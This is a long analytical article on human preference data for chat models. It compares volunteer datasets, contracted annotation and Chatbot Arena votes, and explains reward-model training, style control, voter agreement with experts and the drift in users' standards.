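| Factual knowledge | 42.3 | 43.3 | 49.3 | 49.3 |
| School mathematics | 14.5 | 15.0 | 27.0 | 40.5 |
| General reasoning | 39.3 | 39.6 | 40.4 | 43.3 |
| Questions in 11 languages | 43.2 | 33.4 | 30.5 | 45.6 |
| Programming | 28.6 | 31.9 | 34.1 | 35.9 |
| Open-ended requests, GPT-4 as judge | not tested | 58.1 | 70.5 | 56.5 |
| Average | not given | 36.9 | 42.0 | 45.2 |

Models trained on ShareGPT had the best average score of any single dataset. OpenAssistant came third, behind a set of answers that GPT-4 wrote. On open-ended requests, it did far better than Dolly, another dataset that people wrote from scratch, which scored only 13.7. Although OpenAssistant includes 35 languages, training on it lowered scores on the multilingual test. Wang and colleagues suspect that the style and quality of the training data made models lose abilities they already had.

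The mixture had the best average score, but not the best score on every test. Its mathematics score was close to the 40.0 achieved with a dataset designed to teach step-by-step reasoning, a skill that few people demonstrate in casual chats.

The chat scores need more caution. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, and the table gives the percentage of wins. Across the models, this percentage had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of different tokens (words or word fragments) in a typical answer. ShareGPT's answers averaged 358 tokens, OpenAssistant's 212 and Dolly's 91, the same order as their chat scores. Longer answers may have been more useful, but GPT-4 may also have rated answers higher just for being longer.

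A comparison with human judges supports the second explanation. GPT-4 rated a small model trained on the mixture higher than a model almost ten times its size that was trained only on human-written data. But when Wang and colleagues asked 18 researchers and students whether each answer was acceptable, the larger model appeared to do better. ShareGPT's advantage over OpenAssistant is therefore probably smaller than the chat column suggests, although ShareGPT also scored higher on factual knowledge, mathematics and programming.

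### A small dataset against a large one

The best-known result for OpenAssistant came from *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a memory-saving way to fine-tune large models on a single graphics processor and tested it on several datasets. From OpenAssistant, the team used only the top-ranked reply at each point in a conversation, which left 9,209 examples. They compared the result with training on about 450,000 examples sampled from FLAN v2, a huge collection of academic language tasks.

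The largest model trained on the small OpenAssistant dataset scored much higher on chat than the one trained on FLAN. When GPT-4 judged answers to the 80 Vicuna questions, the OpenAssistant model reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score and the FLAN model reached 48.4%. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, the FLAN model did slightly better, scoring 63.9% to the OpenAssistant model's 62.2%. The model scored 63.4% before training on either dataset, so the volunteers' data made it slightly worse at that test.

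Dettmers and colleagues concluded that a dataset's suitability matters more than its size. This is a fair reading, but the comparison was uneven because FLAN consists largely of tasks with very short answers, averaging 31 tokens in the sample that Wang and colleagues used. A model trained on such short answers will make a poor chatbot however many examples it has seen. The result shows that 9,209 conversations can teach conversation better than 450,000 FLAN exercises, but it doesn't show that a small set of conversations is better than a large one.

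The claim of near-equality with ChatGPT is weaker, because it rests on only 80 questions and has a margin of error of 4.4 percentage points. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated the OpenAssistant model higher than ChatGPT, 1023 to 916. But on 953 messages from OpenAssistant itself, GPT-4 rated ChatGPT slightly higher, 1015 to 1008, even though the OpenAssistant model had trained on similar conversations.

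Dettmers and colleagues also tried HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of 160,800 comparisons by crowdworkers. At 13 billion parameters, a model trained on only the preferred answers, without the rejected ones, reached 62.5% of ChatGPT's score, compared with 90.4% for one trained on OpenAssistant. But Anthropic had collected the comparisons to train reward models, and an answer can be better than its alternative without being good enough to imitate.

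The project had intended the volunteers' rankings for training a reward model, but Dettmers and colleagues used them to choose which answers their model would imitate. They didn't train on lower-ranked replies for comparison, so how much the rankings helped is unknown.

### Larger collections of conversations

OpenAssistant and ShareGPT are now small for public chat datasets. LMSYS-Chat-1M has a million conversations with 25 models. According to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), the conversations came from up to 210,000 IP addresses through the Vicuna demo and Chatbot Arena.

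WildChat began at about the same size and has kept growing. Its creators ran two free chatbots on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, and visitors didn't need an account. The first full version had 1,039,785 conversations, collected from about 205,000 IP addresses between April 2023 and May 2024. According to *WildChat 4.8M Full*, the dataset now has 4,743,336 conversations through the end of July 2025, including 122,921 with OpenAI's early reasoning models.

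Free access drew an unusual mix of users. In the first full version of the dataset, 16% of users were in Russia and 10% in China, where OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT. About 62% of a sample of English conversations involved help with creative or other writing. *WildChat* also reports that automatic filters flagged more than 10% of users' messages as toxic, mostly for sexual content. The collectors paid for every answer and had to suspend the GPT-4 chatbot from July to October 2023 because of the cost.

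WildChat's raw logs were still good enough to train on. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the answers in them scored 6.35 out of 10 on a chat test, again judged by GPT-4. Vicuna scored 6.13 and Meta's own chat version of the same base model scored 6.26, so the differences are small. As with ShareGPT, OpenAI's models had written the answers.

ShareLM, described in *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024), combines existing collections with new conversations that people donate through a browser extension. Because it includes existing collections, its size can't simply be added to that of the others. The extension works with most chat services. Donors can rate individual answers or whole conversations, which provides preference signal without further labelling. They can also delete anything private before it leaves their computer.

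### What researchers use the data for now

The fine-tuning comparisons are out of date because they used models from 2023, and current ones are far stronger. A developer today would have little reason to imitate ChatGPT's answers from that year, but the questions people asked remain more useful.

To study which models produce the best training data, Feuer and Hegde (2025), in *WildChat-50M*, had more than 50 open models write new responses to WildChat's prompts. The prompts users contributed remain in such a dataset, while the original chatbot's answers become one set among many.

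*A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared seven datasets, including 22,079 prompts from OpenAssistant and 181,577 from ShareGPT. These two had the most similar vocabulary of any pair. OpenAssistant's volunteers were inventing questions for a chatbot that didn't exist yet, so the similarity suggests that their questions were fairly realistic, at least in wording.

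Chat logs also show how conversations go wrong. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) examined 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, excluding those that WildChat's creators had tagged as adversarial or explicit. The sample ends in May 2024 and consists mainly of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it can show what kinds of failure occur but not how often current models fail.

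## How does the unpaid volume compare with contracted data?

Arena's text leaderboard drew on 9.2 million votes in November 2026, more than six times the 1.4 million paid comparisons behind Llama 2, Meta's 2023 chat model. Few other published totals are as directly comparable, because they count different things.

### What the published totals count

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) counts about 33,000 prompts in the training set for InstructGPT's reward model. A contractor ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Ranking four answers gives six comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so the total is between about 198,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. These comparisons overlap heavily. If a contractor ranks A above B and B above C, also ranking A above C adds no information. When OpenAI shuffled the comparisons together as if they were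 independent, the reward model overfitted (it memorized its training examples) after a single pass. OpenAI fixed this by processing all the comparisons from one prompt together.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness in Anthropic's data. A typical conversation contained about four comparisons, so the total represents roughly 40,000 conversations. These counts exclude ties and the weakest preferences. Applying the same rule to Arena, where voters can call a tie, would shrink its total.

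Meta also counted comparisons in *Llama 2* (2023), but the conversations averaged about 800 tokens, compared with 250 in Anthropic's helpfulness data.

Large counts from 2025 and 2026 are scarce. Lambert calls collecting preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process, and knows of no open model released with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) mentions a set of 2.4 million comparisons used to train InternLM2-Reward, a family of English and Chinese reward models. That set is private, so outsiders can't check how many of the judgments came from paid annotators.

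According to Lambert, Nvidia's HelpSteer series contains the largest recent human datasets that model developers have released, but these appear to be much smaller. *RightDiff* (2026) describes a pool of about 109,000 comparisons from four public sources, including HelpSteer3. Another of the sources contains 80,000, so if the researchers used all of it, HelpSteer3 supplied fewer than 30,000.

On the unpaid side, Arena's chief executive Angelopoulos gives totals for the whole site in June 2026 in *$100M in eight months*. Text votes were probably less than a tenth of those totals, since Messenger Bot's *Chatbot Arena Explained* (2026) recorded 5.8 million on the text leaderboard in April.

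| Labels | Collection | Count | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted | InstructGPT, 2022 | About 33,000 | Prompts, each with 4 to 9 ranked answers |
| Contracted | Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, 2022 | About 162,000 | Comparisons |
| Contracted | Llama 2, 2023 | 1,418,091 | Comparisons |
| Paid share unknown | InternLM2-Reward, 2024 | 2.4 million | Comparisons |
| Unpaid | OpenAssistant, first release, 2023 | 161,443 | Messages |
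| Unpaid | OpenAssistant, first release, 2023 | 461,292 | Ratings of single messages |
| Unpaid | Meta's heart reactions, 2025 | 1 million, of which 100,000 have hearts | Binary ratings, with no reaction counted as negative |
| Unpaid | Arena, text, November 2026 | 9,241,799 | Comparisons |
| Unpaid | Arena, all tasks, June 2026 | More than 82 million | Comparisons |
| Unpaid | Arena, all tasks, June 2026 | More than 700 million | Conversations |

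Only the rows that count comparisons belong on one scale. OpenAssistant's volunteers also ranked replies, but neither of its totals counts those rankings.

The contracted projects used unpaid contributions too. Many of InstructGPT's prompts came from customers trying out OpenAI's models, and paid contractors judged the answers. Meta combined its own comparisons with public datasets, including more than a million comparisons from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Anthropic's reward models were also first trained on comparisons from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, with community votes as the signal. Those votes were on human-written text, so they aren't preference signal about models, but developers clearly found free votes useful from the beginning.

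### Why an unpaid label may carry less information

A rating of a single answer mixes the quality of the answer with everything else about the conversation. Suppose an answer's appeal is the sum of its quality, q, and an effect u that depends on the user and the topic. When the same person compares two answers to the same prompt, u drops out:

(qA + u) − (qB + u) = qA − qB

With a single rating, u stays in the formula. The following scores are invented, and the curve from the Bradley-Terry formula converts them to probabilities. An ordinary programming answer scores −7, which gives it a 0.09% chance of a heart. A better programming answer scores −6.5 and has a 0.15% chance. An ordinary answer in a friendly goodbye scores −4 and has a 1.8% chance, 12 times that of the better programming answer. A reward model trained on such data will learn much more about goodbyes than about programming.

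Arena's votes avoid this problem because each voter sees two answers, but the voters have no guidelines. Contracted comparisons can be much more structured. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 annotators went through calibration so that they would understand four criteria the same way. They then chose between two reports and had to write down the main reason for each choice, which the researchers used to audit the work. Arena's votes don't include reasons, so researchers can't tell from a vote whether the voter checked every fact or liked the formatting.

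Bai and colleagues mostly let their contracted crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant, hoping that variety would make up for light checking. When they first reviewed their workers, about 20 people had produced some 80% of the data. By contrast, Arena had collected about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users by January 2024, according to Chiang and colleagues.

Paid annotators can also record how strong a preference is. Meta's annotators chose between four levels, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. Meta then subtracted a margin, m, from the difference in scores when calculating the reward model's penalty:

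penalty = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

If the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, the penalty is 0.31 without a margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1. Meta set larger margins for stronger preferences, which pushed the scores in those pairs further apart. The strength labels also identify comparisons where the choice is close to random. Meta's helpfulness model predicted the annotator's choice 80.7% of the time when one answer was significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time when the difference was negligible.

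A buyer can also have several people judge the same pair. If each judge independently has a 70% chance of picking the better answer, a majority of three will pick it 78% of the time. The MultiPref dataset has four judgments of every comparison, two from people with a graduate degree in the subject and two from ordinary crowdworkers. *ResponseRank* (2025) trained on just one of the four, chosen at random, to imitate typical data collection. Most contracted training data therefore probably has no repeat judgments either, although the buyer can order more where they matter. OpenAssistant is an exception among unpaid projects, since its volunteers had guidelines and several of them ranked the same replies.

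Without repeat judgments, a company has to infer from other evidence whether a user was paying attention. *Users as Annotators* (2025) does this by drawing the two answers from models of different strength. On HelpSteer3's prompts, it estimates that people should prefer a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's answer to a half-billion-parameter version's 98% of the time. A user who chooses at that rate has about a 90% chance of picking the larger model in all of five comparisons, while someone clicking at random has a 3% chance.

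### Does it matter who chooses the prompts?

Users ask about whatever they need, so their prompts may be repetitive or unclear. A company paying for labels can choose which prompts to label and which answers to compare. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) treats this choice as an optimization problem. In one experiment, the researchers started with 1,000 prompts and selected 175 comparisons for training.

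The benefit of careful selection depends on the prompts. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) studied how many judgments it takes to show that one model is better than another. When all types of prompt are about equally informative, changing how the judgments are divided among them helps little, and Lee found that most comparisons between models were like this. Curated test sets did better, with 1.5 times less variation between prompts and larger differences between models. The number of judgments needed is proportional to the variance and inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so doubling the difference cuts the number to a quarter. Lee's results concern evaluation, and a training set also needs enough variety to prepare the model for real questions.

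Product ratings have the advantage of covering the company's own current model. Meta's reward models became less accurate as Llama 2 improved and its answers changed, so Meta bought new comparisons of the latest version's answers every week. A company with a popular chatbot gets fresh ratings of its latest model automatically. Arena's votes are less suitable for this because most compare other developers' models.

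### What users don't supply

Users rarely write good answers for a chatbot to imitate. For Llama 2, Meta set aside millions of third-party examples and paid for 27,540 better ones. It stopped there because it found that tens of thousands were enough for a high-quality result. Meta also noticed that the model's answers were often as good as the annotators', which suggested that it could put more annotation effort into comparisons.

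Contractors also do work that few users would do for free. Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to provoke harmful answers and choose the worse of two, and Meta had separate guidelines for safety. Some users try to provoke chatbots, but a company can't rely on them to cover every danger or to mark a refusal as the better answer.

Unpaid data is also scarce for rare topics and languages. In Arena's first nine months, 77% of conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese, and no other language reached 2%. French, Japanese and Spanish therefore had fewer than 4,800 votes each. A laboratory that needs 10,000 comparisons in Japanese can order them, but they are expensive. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000, with six weeks of deliveries, as small, and expects buyers to discard more of the early batches because of quality problems.

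Laboratories can also hire experts through vendors. The Next Web (2026) reports that the annualized revenue of Mercor, which recruits specialists for AI training, passed $1 billion this year. Handshake's revenue from supplying people for AI training almost doubled between January and April, to nearly $1 billion.

This growth suggests that laboratories are spending more on specialists. Lambert also says that, apart from preference data, buyers now want people mainly to write prompts and work on tasks at the limit of what models can do. That would make sense, because some comparisons no longer require a person. One dataset in *RightDiff* pairs correct programs with versions containing deliberate bugs, so the better answer is known in advance. But the revenue figures don't separate comparisons from expert solutions, so they can't show how far spending has moved from comparisons to solutions.

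### How single ratings train a reward model

Meta's heart reactions have no losing answer, so Han and colleagues used binary cross-entropy, a standard penalty for yes-or-no predictions. The reward model reads the conversation and the answer and outputs p, its estimate of the probability of a heart. With y = 1 for a heart and y = 0 for none, the penalty is

L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

If the reward model predicts a 10% chance of a heart and the user leaves one, the penalty is −ln(0.1), or about 2.3. If the user doesn't, the penalty is −ln(0.9), or about 0.11. Training therefore raises the score of an answer with a heart much more than it lowers the score of an answer without one. The trained model can then score several answers to the same prompt, and the differences between the scores serve as predicted preferences even though nobody compared those answers.

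The predicted probabilities should be higher than the real rates, because the training data contained far more hearts than the usual 0.1%. The baseline chat model's answers got an average prediction of 2.2% on a fixed set of prompts, though part of that gap may come from differences between those prompts and normal traffic. The error doesn't matter much when a developer only needs to know which answer scores higher.

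On new data, the reward model had an AUROC of 0.85, which means it scores a random answer with a heart above a random answer without one 85% of the time. But the two answers usually come from different conversations, so the model can do well on this test by recognizing the kind of conversation in which people leave hearts, without being equally good at choosing between two answers to the same prompt.

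Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) trains the chat model directly on answers marked good or bad, without a reward model. It measures how much more likely the model has become to write an answer since before this stage of training, and compares that change with a reference point that reflects how far the model has moved overall. A good answer should end up above the reference point and a bad one below it. The effect levels off as an answer moves further from the reference point, so training changes the model less for answers it already handles as intended.

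KTO is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, not by their absolute value. Developers can weight good and bad examples differently, which helps when a product collects many more of one than the other. Someone still has to decide what counts as a bad example. It is reasonable to count a thumbs-down, but not a missing heart.

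### What is lost without pairs?

Han and colleagues tested whether labels on individual answers can teach a reward model to choose between two answers. They took Anthropic's helpfulness data, in which each prompt has a preferred and a rejected answer, and randomly deleted one of the two. They labeled the remaining answer 1 if it was the preferred one and 0 if it was the rejected one. The resulting dataset resembled one of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

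They trained one reward model on this single-label data with binary cross-entropy, another on the original pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula, and a third on the pairs with binary cross-entropy. They then tested how accurately each model picked the preferred answer in pairs from the test set. The model trained on single labels was about 3% less accurate than the standard Bradley-Terry model. The gap shrank as training continued and became marginal above 100,000 samples.

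Guessing already gives 50% accuracy, so a 3% loss is larger than it sounds. Llama 2's helpfulness model scored 72% on the same dataset. If Meta's standard model did about as well here, losing three percentage points would remove about a seventh of its advantage over guessing. The deletion may also have caused part of the loss, since the model with single labels was trained on only half as many answers.

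The result for more than 100,000 samples covers a narrow range, because *Llama 2* lists 122,387 comparisons in Anthropic's helpfulness data. The gap may stay small with millions of ratings, but this test didn't include that many.

More importantly, paid annotators supplied all the labels. They had seen both answers before choosing, and Anthropic had already removed ties and the weakest preferences. On average, half the labels were positive, compared with one in a thousand for hearts. Every label reflected an annotator's judgment, whereas most zeros in a chat product mean only that the user did nothing. The test therefore measures what is lost by deleting the second answer, not by replacing annotators with users.

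In one respect, the test was harder than one using real ratings would be. It labeled an annotator's preferred answer 1 even if that answer was only the better of two bad ones, whereas a user who presses thumbs-up has usually found the answer good enough on its own.

### Is there more unpaid data than contracted data?

Among text comparisons with published counts, the unpaid volume is larger than the contracted volume. But Arena has collected votes on hundreds of models since 2023, while Meta bought its comparisons for a single model family, Llama 2. At Arena's recent pace of about 12,800 text votes a day, matching Meta's total would take 111 days.

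The published contracted counts are also too old to represent what laboratories buy now. At $100 for an hour of a specialist's work, $1 billion, about a year's revenue for Mercor or Handshake at their recent pace, would buy 10 million hours. If specialists spent all those hours on ten-minute comparisons, they would produce 60 million a year. Arena collects about 72 million votes a year across all tasks. The hourly price and the ten minutes are assumptions, and the true number of comparisons is probably far lower because much of the money goes to other work. Still, contracted data could plausibly exceed Arena's text votes.

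Ratings in chat products are almost certainly more numerous than either. If ChatGPT's users had left hearts as often as users of Meta's chatbot do, OpenAI would have received 1.4 million ratings in about 14 hours in mid-2025, as many as Llama 2 had comparisons. These would be single ratings, mostly on ordinary questions, and no published figure lets us convert them into comparisons. Meta's test comes closest, but it used annotators' labels. Converting them would require training one reward model on users' ratings and another on paid comparisons of the same chatbot's answers, then finding how many ratings the first needs to match the second's accuracy.

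## Do users judge answers as paid annotators and experts do?

Paid annotators often disagree about which of two answers is better, so users can't be expected to match them every time. The contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and a second group, whose rankings OpenAI didn't use for training, agreed about 77% of the time. Two people choosing at random would agree 50% of the time. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the company's crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

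Agreement also depends on how a study treats ties. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared six models' answers to 80 questions and cast about 3,000 votes. On the first question of each conversation, two judges agreed 81% of the time when both picked a winner, but 63% of the time when ties counted as a verdict.

### Do Arena's voters agree with experts?

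Chiang and colleagues had graduate students at Berkeley rejudge 160 Arena battles between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models. The students didn't know which model had written which answer. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

Voters agreed with these experts 73% to 83% of the time. Chiang and colleagues concluded that the votes were of decent quality. They attributed most of the disagreement to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

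The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-4-Turbo usually won. Two judges who both favor the same model will often agree even if neither reads the answers. If one picks GPT-4-Turbo with probability p and the other with probability q, they will agree by coincidence with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Voters preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13B 81.2% of the time, and the first expert did so 89.4% of the time. They would have agreed on 74.6% of battles by chance, but they agreed on 72.8%. The table gives the same calculation, which ignores ties, for each pair of judges.

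| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Judges | Actual agreement | Agreement by coincidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Voters and expert 1 | 72.8% | 74.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | Voters and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73.0% |
| Llama-2-13B | The two experts | 89.8% | 79.1% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Voters and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67.1% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Voters and expert 2 | 83.1% | 70.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | The two experts | 79.4% | 75.6% |

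In the Llama battles, the two experts agreed with each other far more often than either agreed with the voters. But in the battles against GPT-3.5-Turbo, the second expert agreed more often with the voters than with the other expert. With so few battles, an agreement rate near 75% has a margin of error of at least 7 percentage points, so the study is too small to show how much worse voters are than experts, or whether they are worse on every kind of comparison.

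Unreliable votes can still produce the right ranking. The two experts preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama an average of 88% of the time. If voters had the same preferences but picked the wrong answer at random in 9% of battles, GPT-4-Turbo's share would fall to 81%, matching the voters' result. Random mistakes make two models look closer than they are. The better one still wins over thousands of votes, but mistakes that consistently favor one kind of answer don't cancel out.

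Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, ran a newer check on the part of the site where models can search the web. Three expert annotators reviewed 100 samples and, excluding ties, agreed with the voters 68% of the time. For a sample of that size, the true figure could be anywhere from about 59% to 77%. Miroyan and colleagues expected some disagreement, because many questions have no single right answer and only the person who asked knows what they wanted.

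### Surge's review of Arena votes

Surge AI reached a much harsher conclusion when it analyzed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Surge sells contracted annotation, so it benefits if developers lose confidence in unpaid votes.

Surge describes two votes for false answers. One winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular pan, which has almost twice the area. The other misstated when Dorothy says a particular line in *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge also claims that voters skim for two seconds before choosing, but it offers no timing data.

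The 52% figure is hard to interpret because Surge doesn't explain how it chose the votes, who reviewed them or how it counted ties. If every vote had a winner, reviewers who picked winners at random would have disagreed with about half the votes. The results from Berkeley and Search Arena suggest that careful reviewers would agree with voters more often than that on a random sample. Surge may have selected doubtful votes, or its reviewers may have called many ties where voters had picked a winner. The two examples show that voters sometimes reward false answers, but not how often.

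LMArena has defended its voters in general terms, though not in reply to Surge. It says they include subject-matter experts whom labeling firms can't hire, and that these people judge answers to their own questions. They can also choose not to vote if they are unsure.

Users judging answers to their own questions have an important advantage over annotators, who have to guess what the user wanted. But people often ask about things they don't know. Someone who has to ask whether two cake pans are the same size is unlikely to notice if the answer is wrong.

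### How Arena measures the effect of style

Users tend to prefer longer answers with more formatting. To separate this preference from the rest of a model's appeal, Arena's founders introduced style control, which they explain in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). The method adds four features to the Bradley-Terry formula: an answer's length in tokens and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The probability that model A's answer wins becomes

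P(A wins) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

As before, σ turns the total into a probability, and s_A and s_B are the two models' scores. Each z measures how much the two answers differ on one feature, and each γ measures how strongly that difference affects votes. The calculation for length starts with a relative difference:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

A 20-token difference in length therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. LMSYS then rescales the differences to make the effects of the four features comparable.

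A statistical program finds the model scores and style effects that together best predict the votes. It can separate the two because each model writes answers of different lengths and is compared with many other models. If a model wins more often when its answer is the longer one, the program attributes some of those wins to length. The leaderboard then ranks models by score alone, as if every pair of answers had the same style.

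Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249. Suppose two equally good models write answers of 300 and 100 tokens, a relative difference of 0.5, and rescaling turns this into 1.5. Length then adds 0.249 × 1.5, or about 0.37, so the longer answer should win 59% of the time. On Arena's points scale, one unit of rescaled length adds about 43 points, six times the gap between the two leading text models in November 2026.

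The effects of lists, headers and bold text were only 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the effect of lists rose to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so if a study measures only formatting, some of the effect of length will look like an effect of lists.

With style control, GPT-4o-mini fell from sixth place to eleventh and Grok-2-mini from sixth to eighteenth, while Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth. The leading ChatGPT model stayed first.

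### Tone and citations

LMArena's *Sentiment Control* extended the method to emojis and tone. A language model rated the tone of each chatbot's answers on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%.

Users also slightly preferred very negative answers to neutral ones, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them. Adjusting for tone and emojis moved Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick down the rankings and Claude 3.7 up. Users approve of flattery too, though a cheerful answer isn't necessarily flattering.

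Voters seem to reward irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. Search Arena collected about 12,000 votes in seven weeks, and answers with more citations tended to win. Miroyan and colleagues then used a language model to compare claims with the web pages cited for them in about 800 conversations. Supporting citations had an effect of 0.29 on votes, compared with 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

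Voters can't tell a supporting citation from an irrelevant one without opening the link, and few probably do. These results are correlations, so better answers may contain more citations of every kind. But the two effects are nearly equal, which is good evidence that an answer can look well supported to voters when it isn't.

Voters also respond to content. Miroyan and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search in Arena's ordinary text section, and turned off inline citations so that they couldn't influence the vote. Users still preferred the search version on factual questions. The numbers and dates in its answers may have impressed some of them, but being specific is also part of a good factual answer.

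Paid judges have similar weaknesses. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowdworkers, expert annotators and language models to judge deliberately flawed answers. The judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical errors. Paying people doesn't make them check facts unless the task gives them time and instructions to do so, as Chiang and colleagues' task did.

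### What style control can't correct

Style control can't separate the effect of an answer's length from the effect of its thoroughness. Worked steps make a mathematics answer longer, and often better. If the formula attributes the whole benefit to length, a model that explains its reasoning scores lower than it should. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and planned randomized trials to address it. A trial could show users the same content at different lengths and record which version they choose.

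The effect of answer length on votes also varies by type of question. In Search Arena, length had an effect of 0.334 across all questions but only 0.156 on factual ones. Using the overall figure to correct every vote for length would penalize long factual answers too much and other long answers too little.

Style control also can't adjust for features that nobody has measured. Surge believes the false cake pan answer won because it sounded more confident. Unless the formula includes confidence, that win will still raise the score of the model that wrote the answer. Even including confidence wouldn't identify the arithmetic error.

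Style control changes the ranking but not the votes, so a reward model trained on the raw votes will favor long answers unless its developer corrects for length.

Companies that sell paid annotation face the same problem when they rank models by preference. The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking by Scale AI, one such company, that also includes style control.

### Who votes?

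Arena's users are probably not typical chatbot users. Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mainly hobbyists and researchers. By late 2025, a quarter of them worked in software, according to Latent Space's *[State of Evals] LMArena's $1.7B Vision*, an interview with Angelopoulos. Half were logged in, which should make their votes easier to track over time. Search Arena's 11,650 users came from 136 countries, but that doesn't make them representative.

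Arena also publishes a leaderboard based only on prompts from expert contributors, and others for particular occupations. These leaderboards reduce the risk that voters can't understand the answers, though even an expert can vote without checking the answers.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, an attempt by the survey company Prolific to build a more representative sample. Prolific recruited 23,404 people in Britain and the United States, with balanced numbers from 22 groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and politics. Participants earned £9 an hour. They chose their own topics, so they were more like paid users than annotators following detailed guidelines.

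Each participant sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns before judging them. The median conversation had six turns, whereas Arena conversations averaged 1.3 turns in the platform's first nine months. A language model checked for careless participants, and Prolific removed anyone who got three warnings. Petrova and colleagues estimated an overall score for each model and an adjustment for each group, and weighted the groups to match census data.

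Age divided participants more than ethnicity or politics did. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

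These differences can reverse a ranking even when everyone votes carefully. Suppose people under 35 prefer model A to model B 56% of the time, and older people prefer it 46% of the time. On a site where 70% of voters are under 35, A gets 53% of the votes and wins. If only 30% are under 35, A gets 49% and loses. Collecting more votes from the first site would make A's lead look more certain without correcting for the voters' ages.

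HUMAINE covers only two countries, and Prolific has a commercial interest in showing that recruitment matters. But *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) also found substantial differences between groups in Arena's data when it estimated how often two groups would prefer opposite models.

Participants also had trouble judging some qualities. They called a tie in 10% of comparisons when choosing an overall winner, but in 65% when judging trust, ethics and safety. Ordinary conversations may give people little reason to notice a difference in safety. If so, a larger or more representative group of voters won't help much, and developers will need conversations designed to test safety.

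### Do users' standards stay the same?

Users have become harder to please. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied almost 1.3 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They included only model versions that developers kept unchanged, so any change in the votes had to come from the voters, their prompts or the site.

When users compared the same two models again, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs were compared often in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose for every one of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Voters had raised their standards but hadn't changed their minds about which model was better, since the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner in 2024 stayed the same.

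A change in who was voting can't explain all of this, because individual voters also became harsher. Chen and colleagues tracked voters by network address, which can't always distinguish people who share a connection. The increase persisted when they controlled for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts. Newcomers in 2024 were also harsher on their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023. Voters were probably harsher because they had seen better models and expected more.

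Thumbs-up ratings may drift in the same way, because users giving them also judge an answer against a standard in their heads. If they do, a reward model trained on two years of ratings will learn from inconsistent standards. An A/B test avoids the problem because users rate both versions during the same period. Chen and colleagues removed most of the drift on Arena by estimating each month's change from other models, which reduced the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. A company could do something similar by keeping an old model in service as a reference.

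Written guidelines can also help paid annotators apply the same standard from month to month. But annotators following guidelines from 2023 might accept answers that users now consider poor.

### Could eBay train on its customers' stars?

In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (2018), Kreutzer and colleagues trained a translation model on the one-to-five-star ratings that eBay customers had given machine translations. The ratings weren't reliable enough to produce a significant improvement, but feedback inferred from customers' searches did improve the translations.

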